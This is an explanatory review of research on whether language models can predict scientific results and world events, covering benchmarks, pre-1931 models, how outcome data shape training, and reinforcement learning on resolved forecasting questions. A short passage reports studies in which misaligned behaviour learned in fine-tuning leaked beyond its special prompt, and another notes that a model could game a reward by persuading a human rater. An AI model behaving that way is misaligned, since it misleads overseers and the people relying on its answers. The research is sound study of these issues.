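Scientific papers can be used to test how much a model learns from text, because researchers can choose results published after the training data. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) built a test called BrainBench from abstracts in the *Journal of Neuroscience*. Each question shows the original abstract next to a version with substantially different results, and the task is to pick the original. A follow-up using the same test, *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, gives examples of the changes, such as replacing "decreases" with "increases" or swapping the roles of two brain regions.

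Guessing would be right half the time. The 171 neuroscientists who took part were right 63.4% of the time. When Luo and colleagues kept only answers from the fifth of respondents who rated their own expertise on the question highest, accuracy rose only to 66.2%. The 15 language models averaged 81.4%, and some that did well had only 7 billion weights, which is small for a language model.

Luo and colleagues found no sign that the models had memorized the abstracts, and the models did no better on articles from early 2023 than on later ones. The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences containing the altered results, so they had been using the background and methods to judge which result was likelier, not just spotting awkward edits. The models also found different questions difficult than the experts did. The correlation between how difficult a model and the experts found each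 question averaged 0.15, compared with 0.75 between two models.

The BrainBench results are good evidence that the literature contains information about future findings that experts fail to use. They are weaker evidence that the models learned how brains work, because the benchmark's correct answer is the result that the journal published. If a published finding later fails to replicate, a model that picked it is still marked correct, and if journals prefer striking effects, a model can score higher by favoring them too. Testing the same models on replications, or on results that researchers never published, would help show whether they learned how brains work or what journals publish.

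Later tests have been less encouraging. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models descriptions of 405 experiments in physics, biology and chemistry, from studies that appeared after March 2025, and asked them to predict the outcomes. Some questions were multiple choice, and others required a written explanation or a number. Models and human experts both did badly, with the models right 14% to 26% of the time and the experts about 20%. These figures aren't comparable with BrainBench's, since picking one of two abstracts is much easier than producing a number.

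Background knowledge chosen by experts raised the models' accuracy by about 3 percentage points on average, but background the models wrote themselves often lowered it. This is some evidence against the idea that the models already have the relevant knowledge and only need to be reminded of it.

*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested separately whether models could predict how an advance would happen and whether it would happen. The researchers turned 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026 into questions for six models. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 picked the method behind an advance from four options 79.2% of the time, but it was right 49.1% of the time about whether a described advance would happen by a certain date. None of the six models scored above 53% on the second task, and answering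 "no" to every question would have scored 57%.

The questions may be part of the trouble, because Wu and colleagues built them from advances that had already happened, which a forecaster can't do. One question was whether a study would show, by December 2025, that a certain type of opioid drug improves pain relief in mice without increasing particular side effects. GPT-5.4 answered no, reasoning that such an exact finding was unlikely to appear by then. The finding did appear, but the reasoning was sensible, because most predictions that specific don't come true.

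The models did about equally badly on advances from before their training data ended. GPT-5.4 scored about 50% on those, although its training data could have covered many of them. An inability to predict the future can't explain that score. Perhaps the model never learned about these papers, or perhaps it did, but the question didn't elicit the knowledge.

### Models that stop in 1913 or 1930

A model's foresight is hard to test on events it may have read about. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that telling a modern model to act as if it were living in an earlier year doesn't reliably remove its later knowledge. So some researchers train models from scratch on old text. Finance researchers have trained families of models with a separate training cutoff for each year between 2000 and 2024, to stop them from "predicting" market movements they had read about. Other researchers use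 much older text.

The model that Levine and colleagues introduced, talkie, has 13 billion weights and learned from 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a smaller model, TypewriterLM, on 54 billion tokens that end in 1913. Both teams measured how surprising later events were to the models. For a description to which the model gives probability $p$, the measure is

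$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{-\ln p}{\ln 2 \times \text{length in bytes}}.$$

A byte is roughly one English letter. If the score for an 80-byte description rises from 1.2 to 1.4 bits per byte, the total rises by 16 bits, which means the model assigns the description a probability $2^{16}$, or about 65,000, times lower.

Levine and colleagues applied the measure to nearly 5,000 event descriptions from the *New York Times*. Surprise rose for events after 1930, most clearly for those in the 1950s and 1960s, then levelled off. *A Language Model from 1913* reports a similar rise for historical models on 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025, while surprise stayed roughly flat for a modern model.

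These results help check that the cutoffs work, but they provide little evidence about foresight. A model with a 1930 cutoff may assign a low probability to a description of a satellite launch because of the event or because of the vocabulary. A better test would pair each event with an equally modern-sounding one that didn't happen and compare the two probabilities, much as BrainBench does with abstracts. Levine and colleagues call their measurement an early attempt and plan to develop better ones.

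Text written after a historical model's cutoff date can also leak into its training data. Talkie, a model with 13 billion weights, has learned some facts about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. TypewriterLM gave correct information about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, which its developers traced to a periodical that library records had dated by the year its first volume appeared. According to the model card for *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, a version of another historical model, the standard GPT-1900 base includes some data from after 1900. *A Language Model from 1913* detected leaks for under 1% of later events, even on a lenient standard, but a single leaked page could undermine a claim that a model had predicted something.

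Levine and colleagues also tested talkie on computer programming, which nobody in 1930 had written about. They showed it some short Python programs and asked it to write new ones. Given a program that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward, talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Its other successes were also one-line programs or small changes to the examples. This is a step beyond the training text, but a much smaller one than discovering general relativity would be.

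These models are weak for other reasons, so their modest results don't show that old text contains too little information. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, talkie scored 49.8%, about the same as GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with roughly an eighth as many weights. Scanning errors are one cause. In a controlled comparison, models trained on conventional machine transcriptions of old books learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same books.

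### Getting the answer out

The historical models also provide some of the clearest evidence that a model's answers can understate what it has learned. *A Language Model from 1913* tests each model on events from before its cutoff, requiring both the right year and some other correct information. The base version of talkie met this standard for 2.9% of events, and the version fine-tuned to follow instructions met it for 34.5%. Some of the added facts may have come from the fine-tuning itself, which included conversations with a modern model. But TypewriterLM's score also rose, from 0.9% to 6.2%, after fine-tuning on answers taken only from documents written before 1914. The base models probably already had much of this knowledge but didn't produce it when asked a plain question.

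On BrainBench, by contrast, models fine-tuned for conversation did slightly worse than the base models they came from. Luo and colleagues calculated the probability each model assigned to the two abstracts and counted the more probable one as its choice, instead of asking the model a question. Fine-tuning for conversation seems to help when a model has to answer in words, and to hurt slightly when researchers read the probabilities directly.

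The method of questioning also matters for measuring a model's confidence. In BrainBench, a large gap between the two probabilities was a sign that the model was likely to be right. Sehwag and colleagues asked models to state their confidence in words, and accuracy stayed near 20% whatever the stated confidence. The human experts in the same study were right about 5% of the time on outcomes they considered unpredictable and about 80% on those they considered most predictable. The two studies' tasks and models differed too much to attribute the whole difference in results to the method, but the results are consistent with what one would expect if models contain information about their own reliability that their stated confidence doesn't reflect.

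*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) reports a similar failure. Leading models of the time did no better than random guessing at predicting which of two AI research ideas would work better, even with a program that fetched relevant papers for them. The paper concludes that researchers need better ways to elicit what models can do. That may be right, but a failure to answer doesn't show whether the model lacks the knowledge or has it and needs to be asked differently. Researchers can try different ways of asking about events from before 1913 and keep the one that gives the most correct answers. They can't do that for the contractor who may have cut corners, because they don't know the correct answer.

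## What a model learns from a mixture of text and outcomes

If a council doubts a model's optimistic answer about its library, it can collect the completion dates of earlier projects and have a developer train the model on them. What the model learns depends on how the developer adds the dates, how many there are, and whether anything distinguishes them from the rest of the training data.

### Ways of adding outcomes

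The simplest method is to write outcome records as ordinary documents. The developer turns each file into a line such as "Planned for 1 March, opened 9 October", or into a question about the project followed by the true answer, and shuffles these lines into the pretraining text. Training applies the same loss to every token, as usual. A few hundred files would have little effect among millions of web pages, so the developer may also repeat the files or drop some of the pages. *Lotus* (2026), which trains one model both to forecast measured time series and to describe them in words, uses preset weights to determine how often training draws on each source, regardless of its size.

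Newspapers already report many outcomes, and a developer can use them by telling the model which edition came first. Adam Jermyn, one of Hubinger's co-authors, suggested in an online discussion that developers train a model to predict tomorrow's newspaper from today's. A developer could put Monday's edition and the time gap in the prompt, and calculate the loss only on Tuesday's edition. Jermyn thought the time stamps were important for getting the model to simulate actual histories. In ordinary pretraining, as Hubinger and colleagues point out, the model has to estimate the date of each text.

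The proposal is appealing because Tuesday's reporter knows whether the library opened, while everyone quoted on Monday was guessing. But the model would still be learning what newspapers print. If 70% of libraries open late, and a newspaper reports 90% of late openings but only 30% of punctual ones, then 87.5% of its reports on openings describe a delay. The model may also have learned the answer from Thursday's edition earlier in training, in which case it is remembering the outcome instead of predicting it. *TiMoE* (2025) addresses this kind of leak by training separate models on text from different periods. For a dated question, the system uses only the models whose data come from that date or earlier.

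Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021), in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, tested how much dates alone help. They trained models to fill in missing names in news from 2010 to 2018, with or without a prefix such as "year: 2014". Without the year, the training text has LeBron James playing for both the Cavaliers and the Lakers, so the model has little confidence in either team. When asked who chaired the Federal Reserve in 2019, the model trained without years answered Janet Yellen, while the one trained with them correctly answered Jerome Powell.

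The dated model also predicted news from 2019 and 2020 slightly better. Its perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average loss, was 13.6, compared with 14.4 for the undated model. But when tested on facts that change over time, no model predicted the changes that came after 2018. The dated model did better on those questions because it carried forward the facts that hadn't changed. The models were given a year and a sentence, without the previous day's news, so the results don't settle whether Jermyn's proposal would work, though they suggest that dates alone don't teach a model to predict change.

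Developers can also pretrain a model on text and then score its predictions against outcomes. In *Time-R1* (2025), the model predicts the date of a news event from its headline and summary, and reinforcement learning rewards good predictions. The training data included 7,000 real articles from January to July 2024. For the later months, which the test would cover, *Time-R1* used articles that another model had generated. This protected the test from leaks, but a generated article doesn't record an outcome, because its date would be the same whatever happened in those months.

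A model can also learn from text and outcomes at the same time. Lotus has a separate component that predicts the next stretch of a time series, and training on its forecast errors also adjusts weights the model uses for language. *Chronicle* (2026) pretrains a single model on text and time series together. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the model scored 65.1%, close to the 67.8% scored by a text-only model about four times as large. Training on outcomes therefore need not make a model much worse at language.

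With a separate objective, the developer can choose whether to reward accurate probabilities or only right answers.

### Asking for a project that finishes on time

Developers can also use outcomes as instructions. A decision transformer learns from records to predict the action somebody took, given the situation and the total reward that followed, called the return. A user can then enter a high return, and the model produces the actions that usually went with it. A council could similarly prompt a language model for the plan of a library that opened on schedule.

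This method goes wrong when results depend partly on luck. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, describe a game with three actions that appear equally often in the training records. One of them always earns a reward of 1. Another is a gamble that earns 1 half the time and otherwise loses so much that its average is −2.5. Among the records that ended with a reward of 1, two-thirds used the safe action and one-third used this gamble. A model that someone asks for a reward of 1 copies these proportions, so its average reward is

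$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times 1+\tfrac{1}{3}\times(-2.5)=-0.17,$$

even though it could earn 1 every time. More data doesn't help, because the records in which the gamble lost never have a return of 1.

Construction plans would have the same problem. Suppose half of all plans leave spare time for bad weather, and 90% of the projects with spare time finish on schedule, compared with 45% of those without. Then a third of the projects that finished on schedule had no spare time. A model that produces plans typical of successful projects would leave out spare time in a third of its plans, and only 75% of its projects would finish on schedule.

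Paster and colleagues prove that the method reliably reaches a goal only if the goal carries no extra information about how the environment responded to the actions. With $s_t$ for the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ for the action and $z$ for the goal, the condition is

$$p(s_t \mid s_0,a_0,\ldots,a_{t-1})=p(s_t \mid s_0,a_0,\ldots,a_{t-1},z).$$

"Finished on schedule" fails this test, because a project that finished on schedule is more likely to have had a dry winter.

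Their remedy, ESPER, groups the records by what the player did, not by how lucky they were. It labels each record with the average return of its group and trains the model on those labels. In the gambling game, this raised the model's best average reward from −0.02 to the maximum of 1. It also raised scores from 0.80 to 0.99 in Connect Four against an unpredictable opponent, and from 0.57 to 0.81 in the puzzle game 2048, where the maximum is again 1. The equivalent for building plans would be to label each plan with the success rate of similar plans instead of its own result.

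### The average of two answers

When a developer mixes outcome records into ordinary text, the result is easiest to work out if both have exactly the same format. Suppose a share $h$ of people's answers about building projects are "on schedule", a share $r$ of projects actually finish on schedule, and outcomes make up a share $w$ of the examples. As with ordinary text, the loss is lowest when the model's probability of "on schedule", $q$, equals the share of all the examples that continue that way:

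$$q=(1-w)h+wr.$$

If $h$ is 0.8, $r$ is 0.3 and 10% of the examples are outcomes, the model gives "on schedule" a probability of 0.75. "On schedule" remains the more likely answer until outcomes make up 60% of the examples, and its probability falls to 0.35 only when they make up 90%. These intermediate probabilities are also hard to use, because they match neither how often people say a project is on schedule nor how often it is.

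The share $w$ covers only examples about the same kind of project, so a large collection of weather records would not raise it. Adding the council's 300 completion records to a million online comments about building projects would move the model's answer by about 0.00015. Repeating the records would raise $w$, but each one would have to appear more than 3,000 times for $w$ to reach one half.

The formula also assumes that training shuffles the examples and gets close to the lowest possible loss. In *Specialists Learn Faster*, Zhao and Zhu (2026) generated records of 25,000 invented people whose employers and other details changed between 2000 and 2024. Models that received each person's records in date order did well on the most recent facts and badly on earlier ones, while models that received the same records shuffled did reasonably well on all years. A developer who saves the outcome records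 for the end of training might therefore get an answer near 0.3 from data that would have given 0.75 if shuffled.

### Training on contradictory solutions

An experiment in Krestnikov's *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) comes close to testing the formula. In the main version, Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Krestnikov then measured the correct solution's share of the total probability a model gave to that solution and every wrong one the problem generator could have produced. A model that only matches the frequencies in its training data would give the correct solution a 50% share.

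When the wrong solutions followed one consistent false rule, the correct ones got between 43.5% and 48.8%, depending on the size of the model. Most of the shortfall was because the false solutions were slightly shorter, which makes them more probable. In a later test on unseen problems, models with between 418 million and 3.08 billion weights gave the correct solutions between 49.3% and 50.7%. True solutions had no advantage over consistently false ones, as the formula implies. The one exception was a false rule that changed only the first multiplication in a problem. Against that rule, a model with 86 million weights gave the correct solution 55.6%, and Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this.

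Krestnikov also varied the share of solutions that followed the false rule. When it was 60%, the model gave the false solution the higher probability in 72% of comparisons, and when it was 80%, in 90%. These percentages are how often the false solution was more probable, not how probable it was, so they support the direction of the formula but don't test its exact value.

The model favored unpredictable errors somewhat less. When each wrong solution contained a randomly chosen error, the 86-million-weight model assigned the correct solutions a probability of 59%. With four such errors for every correct solution, it assigned them 36%, compared with the 20% expected if it had matched their frequency in the training data. Smaller models showed no such preference for correct solutions on the main set of problems. Optimism about building projects is more like the consistent rule, because most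 people err in the same direction, so there is little reason to expect a model to filter it out.

Varied errors can also help a model give the right answer, even if it has no preference for the truth. Similarly, weaker chess players make different mistakes, so the best move is still the most likely one. In Krestnikov's experiment, the 86-million-weight model solved 52.8% of test problems after training with random errors and 35.5% after training with a consistent false rule.

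The formula can fail completely if a model never learns the outcome records. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) mixed invented biographies with ordinary web text and tested whether models could recall the details. A model with 410 million weights recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 30% of its training data, but recalled 80% of the details when they made up 40%. Longer training barely helped when the share was below the threshold at which recall jumped. A model with 70 million weights recalled almost nothing at a 20% share, even though each biography had appeared about 3,000 times.

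Gu and colleagues explain this by limited capacity. A small model lowers its loss most by using its weights for web text, and the biographies become worth learning only when they are common enough. This threshold is lower for larger models. A single frequency, such as 30% of projects finishing on time, should take far less capacity than thousands of separate biographies. But the researchers found a similar threshold for calculating the slope of a line, so a general pattern can also go unlearned when its examples are too rare. They also found that models could learn more from a small source if the developer kept fewer records and repeated each one more often, or rewrote the records more compactly. A small model might therefore learn more from 100 of the council's files than from all 300.

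### When the model can tell the sources apart

Completion records seldom look like ordinary writing about buildings. They have reference numbers and pairs of dates, while press releases have quotations from the mayor. Any such difference can act as a source marker. If the marker always identifies the source, the model can give separate answers, $q_{\text{text}}$ and $q_{\text{outcome}}$, and its average loss becomes

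$$(1-w)\,\ell(h,q_{\text{text}})+w\,\ell(r,q_{\text{outcome}}),$$

where $\ell(p,q)=-p\ln q-(1-p)\ln(1-q)$. Each part is lowest when its answer matches its own source. The model therefore learns 0.8 for text and 0.3 for outcomes at any $w$ above zero, provided it has enough data and capacity to learn both. The mixture has added a second answer without changing the usual one.

A question from the council may not clearly match either source. If the model assigns probability $m$ to the question being the start of an outcome record, its best answer is $(1-m)h+mr$. When $m$ is 2%, this comes to 0.79, almost the same answer as before.

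Adding more outcome records raises $m$, but only slowly if the question looks like ordinary text. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{m}{1-m}=\frac{w}{1-w}\times\frac{p(\text{question}\mid\text{outcome record})}{p(\text{question}\mid\text{ordinary text})}.$$

If $w$ is 10% and the council's wording is 5.5 times as common in ordinary text as in outcome records, $m$ is about 2%. The table shows the probability of "on schedule" for other mixtures.

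| Share of outcome records | Sources look identical | Question looks like ordinary text | Question has the outcome marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.795 | 0.799 | 0.30 |
| 10% | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.30 |
| 90% | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.30 |

How strongly training pushes a model to use a marker depends on how much loss the marker saves. Zhao and Zhu worked this out for the years attached to their biographical records. The saving equals the conditional mutual information between a fact's value and the year, which measures how much the year reveals about the value once you know which fact it is. Applied to source markers, their result gives

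$$\text{saving}=H(q)-(1-w)H(h)-wH(r),$$

where $H(x)=-x\ln x-(1-x)\ln(1-x)$ and $q$ is the average from the mixture formula. In the building example, the marker saves 0.051 per answer when outcomes are 10% of the mixture and 0.006 when they are 1%.

In Zhao and Zhu's date-ordered training, the year barely helped the models predict records because neighbouring records of the same person mostly agreed, and the models made little use of it. Shuffling brought contradictory records close together, so the year became useful. By the same reasoning, a source marker should matter most when outcomes and opinions are shuffled together. If a final stage of training contains only outcome records, every example has the marker, so the marker doesn't help prediction, and the model should be less likely to confine what it learns to marked questions.

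Markers can preserve a model's old answers when it trains on new material. Dhingra and colleagues continued training their models on mixtures of news from 2019 and earlier years. The models trained without date markers improved on 2019 but got worse on 2010 to 2018. Those trained with date markers also improved on 2019, and they lost very little on earlier years as long as the new material made up no more than 60% of the mixture. Preserving old answers is useful when they were correct for their time, but in the library example it would preserve the hopeful answer.

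A model may distinguish the sources even if the developer removes every visible tag. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) examined news articles in which annotators had labelled about 2% of event mentions as certainly false. Two mentions from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance. A model can therefore lower its loss by tracking how reliable the current document seems.

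The separation is often incomplete. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) suggests that models fine-tuned to show an unwanted trait under a special prompt may learn to show it only in that context, although the trait occasionally appears in ordinary answers. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used a special token to contain behaviour learned from risky advice, but prompts that resembled the training prompt raised the measured rate of misaligned behaviour from 0.21 to as much as 0.51.

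*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes this kind of leakage as a ratio, the change in ordinary answers divided by the change under the special prompt. Suppose fine-tuning on marked outcomes lowers the answer under the special prompt from 0.8 to 0.3. With a ratio of 0.2, the ordinary answer falls from 0.8 to 0.7. Some leakage would be welcome for outcome data, but continued training on ordinary text would tend to reverse it.

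Developers can try to make a model less dependent on markers. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes putting web addresses before documents, then omitting them for the last 10% of training so that the model also works without them. But *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports that models trained with source information were worse at inferring the hidden source from short prompts, and a council's question is usually short.

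Alternatively, the council could put the outcome marker in its question. The answer should then be 0.3, as long as the marker is reliable. Hubinger and colleagues note that such labels are only more observations, which someone can fake or apply by mistake. If one in ten "outcome records" is a copied press release, the answer to the marked question rises to 0.35.

### Questions with no recorded outcome

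Suppose the council's files cover libraries and roads but not swimming pools, while ordinary text covers all three. The council then asks a marked question about a pool. One possible rule is to correct people's hopeful answers for every kind of project. Another is to correct them for libraries and roads and repeat the usual answer for pools. For each kind of project $c$, with outcome share $w_c$, the loss from outcome records is

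$$w_c\,\ell(r_c,q_c).$$

For pools, $w_c$ is zero, so this part of the loss is zero whatever probability $q_c$ the model gives. Both rules also give the same answers about libraries, roads and ordinary text, so they fit the training data equally well, and would still do so with more records about libraries and roads.

Even the rule "correct people everywhere" doesn't specify how large the correction should be. For libraries, lowering 80% to 30% could mean subtracting 50 percentage points or dividing the odds by about 9.3. If 60% of people say a pool will finish on schedule, subtracting gives 10%, while dividing the odds gives 14%. The model could also use other evidence about pools, such as news reports of delays, and reach a different figure. All these methods give the same predictions for the recorded projects.

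The rule a model learns depends on which solutions its training and network design favour. It can differ even between versions of the same model, as it did in the tests by Wen and colleagues. Krestnikov's larger models applied the correct rule to problems they had never seen, but they applied the false rule about equally often. Their training data contained correct solutions for every type of problem, so the results don't show how a model would handle a type that had none.

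In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) found that a related skill transferred more broadly. They fine-tuned models on artificial prompts that required sampling from mathematical distributions. One version used the desired probabilities as training targets, and another used individual samples, which is similar to training on individual outcomes. The trained models also gave more varied answers to open-ended requests in ordinary language, although some got worse at arithmetic. But a model can get better at sampling from a distribution without learning to correct what people believe about swimming pools.

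A developer could test for the broader correction by withholding all the road records, training the model on the library records, and comparing its marked answers about roads with the withheld records. A good result would be encouraging, but it might not carry over to questions whose outcomes people never record. A builder who wants to hide poor work has a reason to avoid keeping records and to mislead people about the work, so people's answers to those questions may be further from the truth than their answers about roads.

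## Training on forecasts whose answers are now known

Forecasting questions are a convenient source of outcome data because each one has a date and, eventually, an answer. Polymarket, where people bet money on events, and Metaculus, where they forecast without betting, have thousands of settled questions. A program can also write questions from old newspapers. For example, it can turn a report that a minister resigned in May into a question somebody could have asked in April.

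Since 2025, several groups have trained language models on forecasting questions whose answers are now known, and the models nearly always forecast better afterwards. But a model's forecasts can improve because it has got better at working out what will happen, or just because it has learned to sound less certain. Only the first kind of improvement would help a council judge which of two contractors is more likely to finish its library on time.

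### From a settled question to a reward

Suppose a library opened on schedule on 1 June. To turn this into a training question, a developer picks an earlier date, such as 1 February, and asks the model whether the library will open by 1 June. The prompt can include news articles, but only those from before 1 February, and the model's pretraining data must end before the opening. The model answers several times, each time writing out its reasoning and finishing with a probability. A program scores each probability against the outcome, and training makes the better-scoring responses more likely.

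Most of the experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each response with the others on the same question. Suppose four responses give the library a 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% chance of opening on time, and the reward is the negative Brier score. Since it did open on time, the rewards are −0.64, −0.36, −0.16 and −0.04. Subtracting their average leaves −0.34, −0.06, +0.14 and +0.26, so training pushes the model towards 80%.

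That push is a mistake if only 30% of such libraries open on time. But for the 70% that open late, the four forecasts get the same numbers in reverse order. Over many libraries, the 20% and 40% forecasts each average +0.08, the 60% forecast averages zero and the 80% forecast averages −0.16, so the model moves towards 30%. The target is therefore the event distribution, given the evidence in the prompt. The outcome only sets the reward, so the model doesn't learn the average of human and recorded answers, as it would from a shuffled mixture of the two.

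Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) automated the whole procedure in *Future-as-Label*. They froze a collection of news at a chosen date and generated yes-or-no questions from it about what would happen next. A separate model looked up the answers in later news, and the researchers discarded any question it couldn't settle with confidence. Mistakes by this second model add noise to the training, but it never sees the forecasts, so the forecasting model can't earn rewards by persuading it, as it might persuade a human rater.

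### What training achieved

In the earlier experiments, the developers chose the evidence the model saw. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a model with 14 billion weights on 10,000 Polymarket questions accompanied by news headlines, and later added 100,000 questions that a program had written. On 1,265 newer questions, combining seven forecasts from the trained model gave a Brier score of 0.190. The same model before this training scored 0.215, and OpenAI's o1, a leading model at the time and probably at least ten times larger, scored 0.202. Polymarket's prices scored 0.151.

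*Future-as-Label* reports a larger gain from fewer questions. After training on 5,120 questions, Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, improved its score from 0.247 to 0.179 on 293 questions from Metaculus. A version about seven times larger scored 0.211 without this training. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25. Qwen3-32B was hardly better than that before training, so it had a lot of room to improve.

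The forecasting company Mantic started from a stronger model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and trained it on about 10,000 questions. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (2026) reports the results on a scale where perfect foresight scores 100 and always answering 50% scores 0. Training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave to what actually happened rose from 65% to 69%. The research gathered by Mantic's search programs mattered more than the training. Without it, the model gained only 3 points instead of 7 and never reached the untrained model's score with the research.

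With yes-or-no questions, bad reasoning leads to the right answer about half the time. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) therefore used questions such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine, where a lucky guess is less likely. They generated about 52,000 of these from news articles, added 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, and trained a version of Qwen3 with 8 billion weights on them. On 302 questions about events between May and August 2025, it had a better Brier score than gpt-oss-120b, which had not been trained on the forecasting questions.

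They also found that a proper scoring rule can give a model too little incentive to attempt an answer. Suppose its best guess has a 10% chance of being right. Under their version of the Brier score, stating that guess with 10% confidence earns 0.01 on average, while answering "Unknown" with zero confidence earns 0, so finding a good candidate adds very little reward. A model they trained with this reward answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. When they added 1 to the reward for every correct answer, the share fell to about 4%, and both accuracy and the Brier score improved. The extra point doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so overstating confidence still doesn't increase the expected reward.

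More recent work has also trained models to find their own evidence. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) gave a model with 35 billion weights a search tool and trained it on 2,113 Polymarket questions. On 265 later questions it scored 0.254, and they emphasize that it beat four commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.256. But all five did worse than answering 50% every time would have. The questions were hard, because the researchers kept only those with a market price between 10% and 90%, yet those prices scored 0.189. The lead of 0.002 is also probably too small to establish with 265 questions. Turtel and colleagues had nearly five times as many, and their 95% confidence interval for a single model was still about 0.012 either way. Comparing two models on the same questions is more precise than that, but probably not by enough.

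Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, had a model forecast the same event at several dates, each time searching the news published by then. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion weights, on 1,028 Polymarket events. Many of these had more than two possible outcomes, for which the Brier score sums the squared errors over all outcomes and can reach 2. On 230 events from March to May 2026, training lowered the score from 0.731 to 0.626, close to Claude Sonnet 4.6's 0.624. A forecast that spread the probability evenly over the options scored 0.771.

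All of these experiments use past events. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FutureWorld*, instead asked models about the next day's events. Each evening their system posed 500 questions, such as whether the high temperature in Dallas would fall within a certain range, and stored the models' searches and forecasts. The following evening it looked up the answers, calculated the rewards and updated the models. After eight days, three small models with 3 to 8 billion weights had generally become more accurate and better calibrated. The system discarded about 36% of the questions because their answers weren't yet available. A model trained this way therefore learns mostly about events that people report promptly, and answers that take longer to arrive could differ from the rest.

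### Better calibration or better judgment

A Brier score combines two abilities, and a calculation from 1973 by the meteorologist Allan Murphy separates them. Sort the forecasts into groups by stated probability. For each group $g$, let $w_g$ be its share of all forecasts, $f_g$ the stated probability and $o_g$ the frequency with which the events happened. With $\bar o$ for the overall frequency,

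$$\text{Brier}=\sum_g w_g(f_g-o_g)^2-\sum_g w_g(o_g-\bar o)^2+\bar o(1-\bar o).$$

The first term is the calibration error. The second is the resolution, which measures how well the forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones. The last term depends only on the questions.

In the town where it rains on 30% of days, the forecaster can sort the days into two equal groups, one with a 50% chance of rain and one with 10%. The last term is 0.21 and her resolution is 0.04, so with perfect calibration she scores 0.17. If she says 80% instead of 50% on the rainier days, her calibration error is 0.045 and her score rises to 0.215. This is worse than the 0.21 scored by someone who can't tell the days apart and says 30% every day. Teaching her to say 50% on the rainier days would bring her score back to 0.17 without teaching her anything more about the weather.

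Most of the experiments report the expected calibration error instead of this split. This error is the average size of the gap between $f_g$ and $o_g$. If the gap is about the same size in every group, squaring the error gives a rough estimate of the first term of Murphy's formula. The table does this for three sets of results. The third set comes from *Foresight-32B beats frontier LLMs on live Polymarket predictions*, by Lightning Rod Labs, the company behind much of this work.

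| Test | Brier score | Expected calibration error | Estimated fall due to calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, Polymarket | 0.215 to 0.190 | 0.089 to 0.062 | 0.004 of 0.025 |
| *Future-as-Label*, Metaculus | 0.247 to 0.179 | 0.218 to 0.104 | 0.036 of 0.068 |
| *Future-as-Label*, generated questions | 0.243 to 0.198 | 0.173 to 0.060 | 0.026 of 0.045 |
| Lightning Rod Labs, live Polymarket | 0.253 to 0.199 | 0.192 to 0.060 | 0.033 of 0.054 |

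On these estimates, calibration accounts for somewhat more than half of the improvement in the last three rows, and resolution for the rest. Calibration's true share is probably larger, because uneven gaps make the squared term bigger and the untrained models started with more error. The first row differs partly because that model was much better calibrated before training. Its final score also comes from seven combined forecasts, which may have helped. But combining seven forecasts from the untrained model in *Future-as-Label* changed its score little, improving it slightly on one test and worsening it on the other.

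A model can gain calibration simply by learning how often the answer is "yes". If it did only this, it would give every question the same probability, and its forecasts would have no resolution. In the tournament that Mantic used for testing, giving every question an 18.8% chance, the frequency from the previous tournament, would have scored 22.3, more than half of what gpt-oss-120b scored before training. Xu et al. (2026) warn in their survey of the field, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, that rewards based only on outcomes may encourage a model to fall back on such base rates.

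AlphaBet provides the best evidence that training improves more than calibration. The answer the trained model rated most likely was right 50.5% of the time, up from 41.6%. Making overconfident probabilities less extreme can't produce that gain, because it doesn't change which answer is rated most likely.

Ye and colleagues also tested whether training had made the model better at finding evidence or at using it. They saved the articles that the trained and untrained models had found, and had several models forecast from each set without searching. Every model did better with the trained model's articles, but only by 0.011 to 0.016. Given the same articles, the trained model beat the untrained one by about 0.06. Without any articles, it still did better by 0.035, so more than half of that advantage didn't come from reading the news more skilfully. That part may have come from better default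 probabilities or more careful reasoning about the question itself.

### Questions unlike those in training

There is fairly good evidence that the forecasting gains extend beyond Polymarket questions, which suggests they don't come only from habits that work there. The model in *Future-as-Label* trained only on generated questions but improved at least as much on questions people wrote for Metaculus. Chandak and colleagues tested their model on newspapers it hadn't trained on. Han and colleagues trained on yes-or-no questions and found gains on a test that also included multiple-choice questions and numerical ones, such as the price of pigs.

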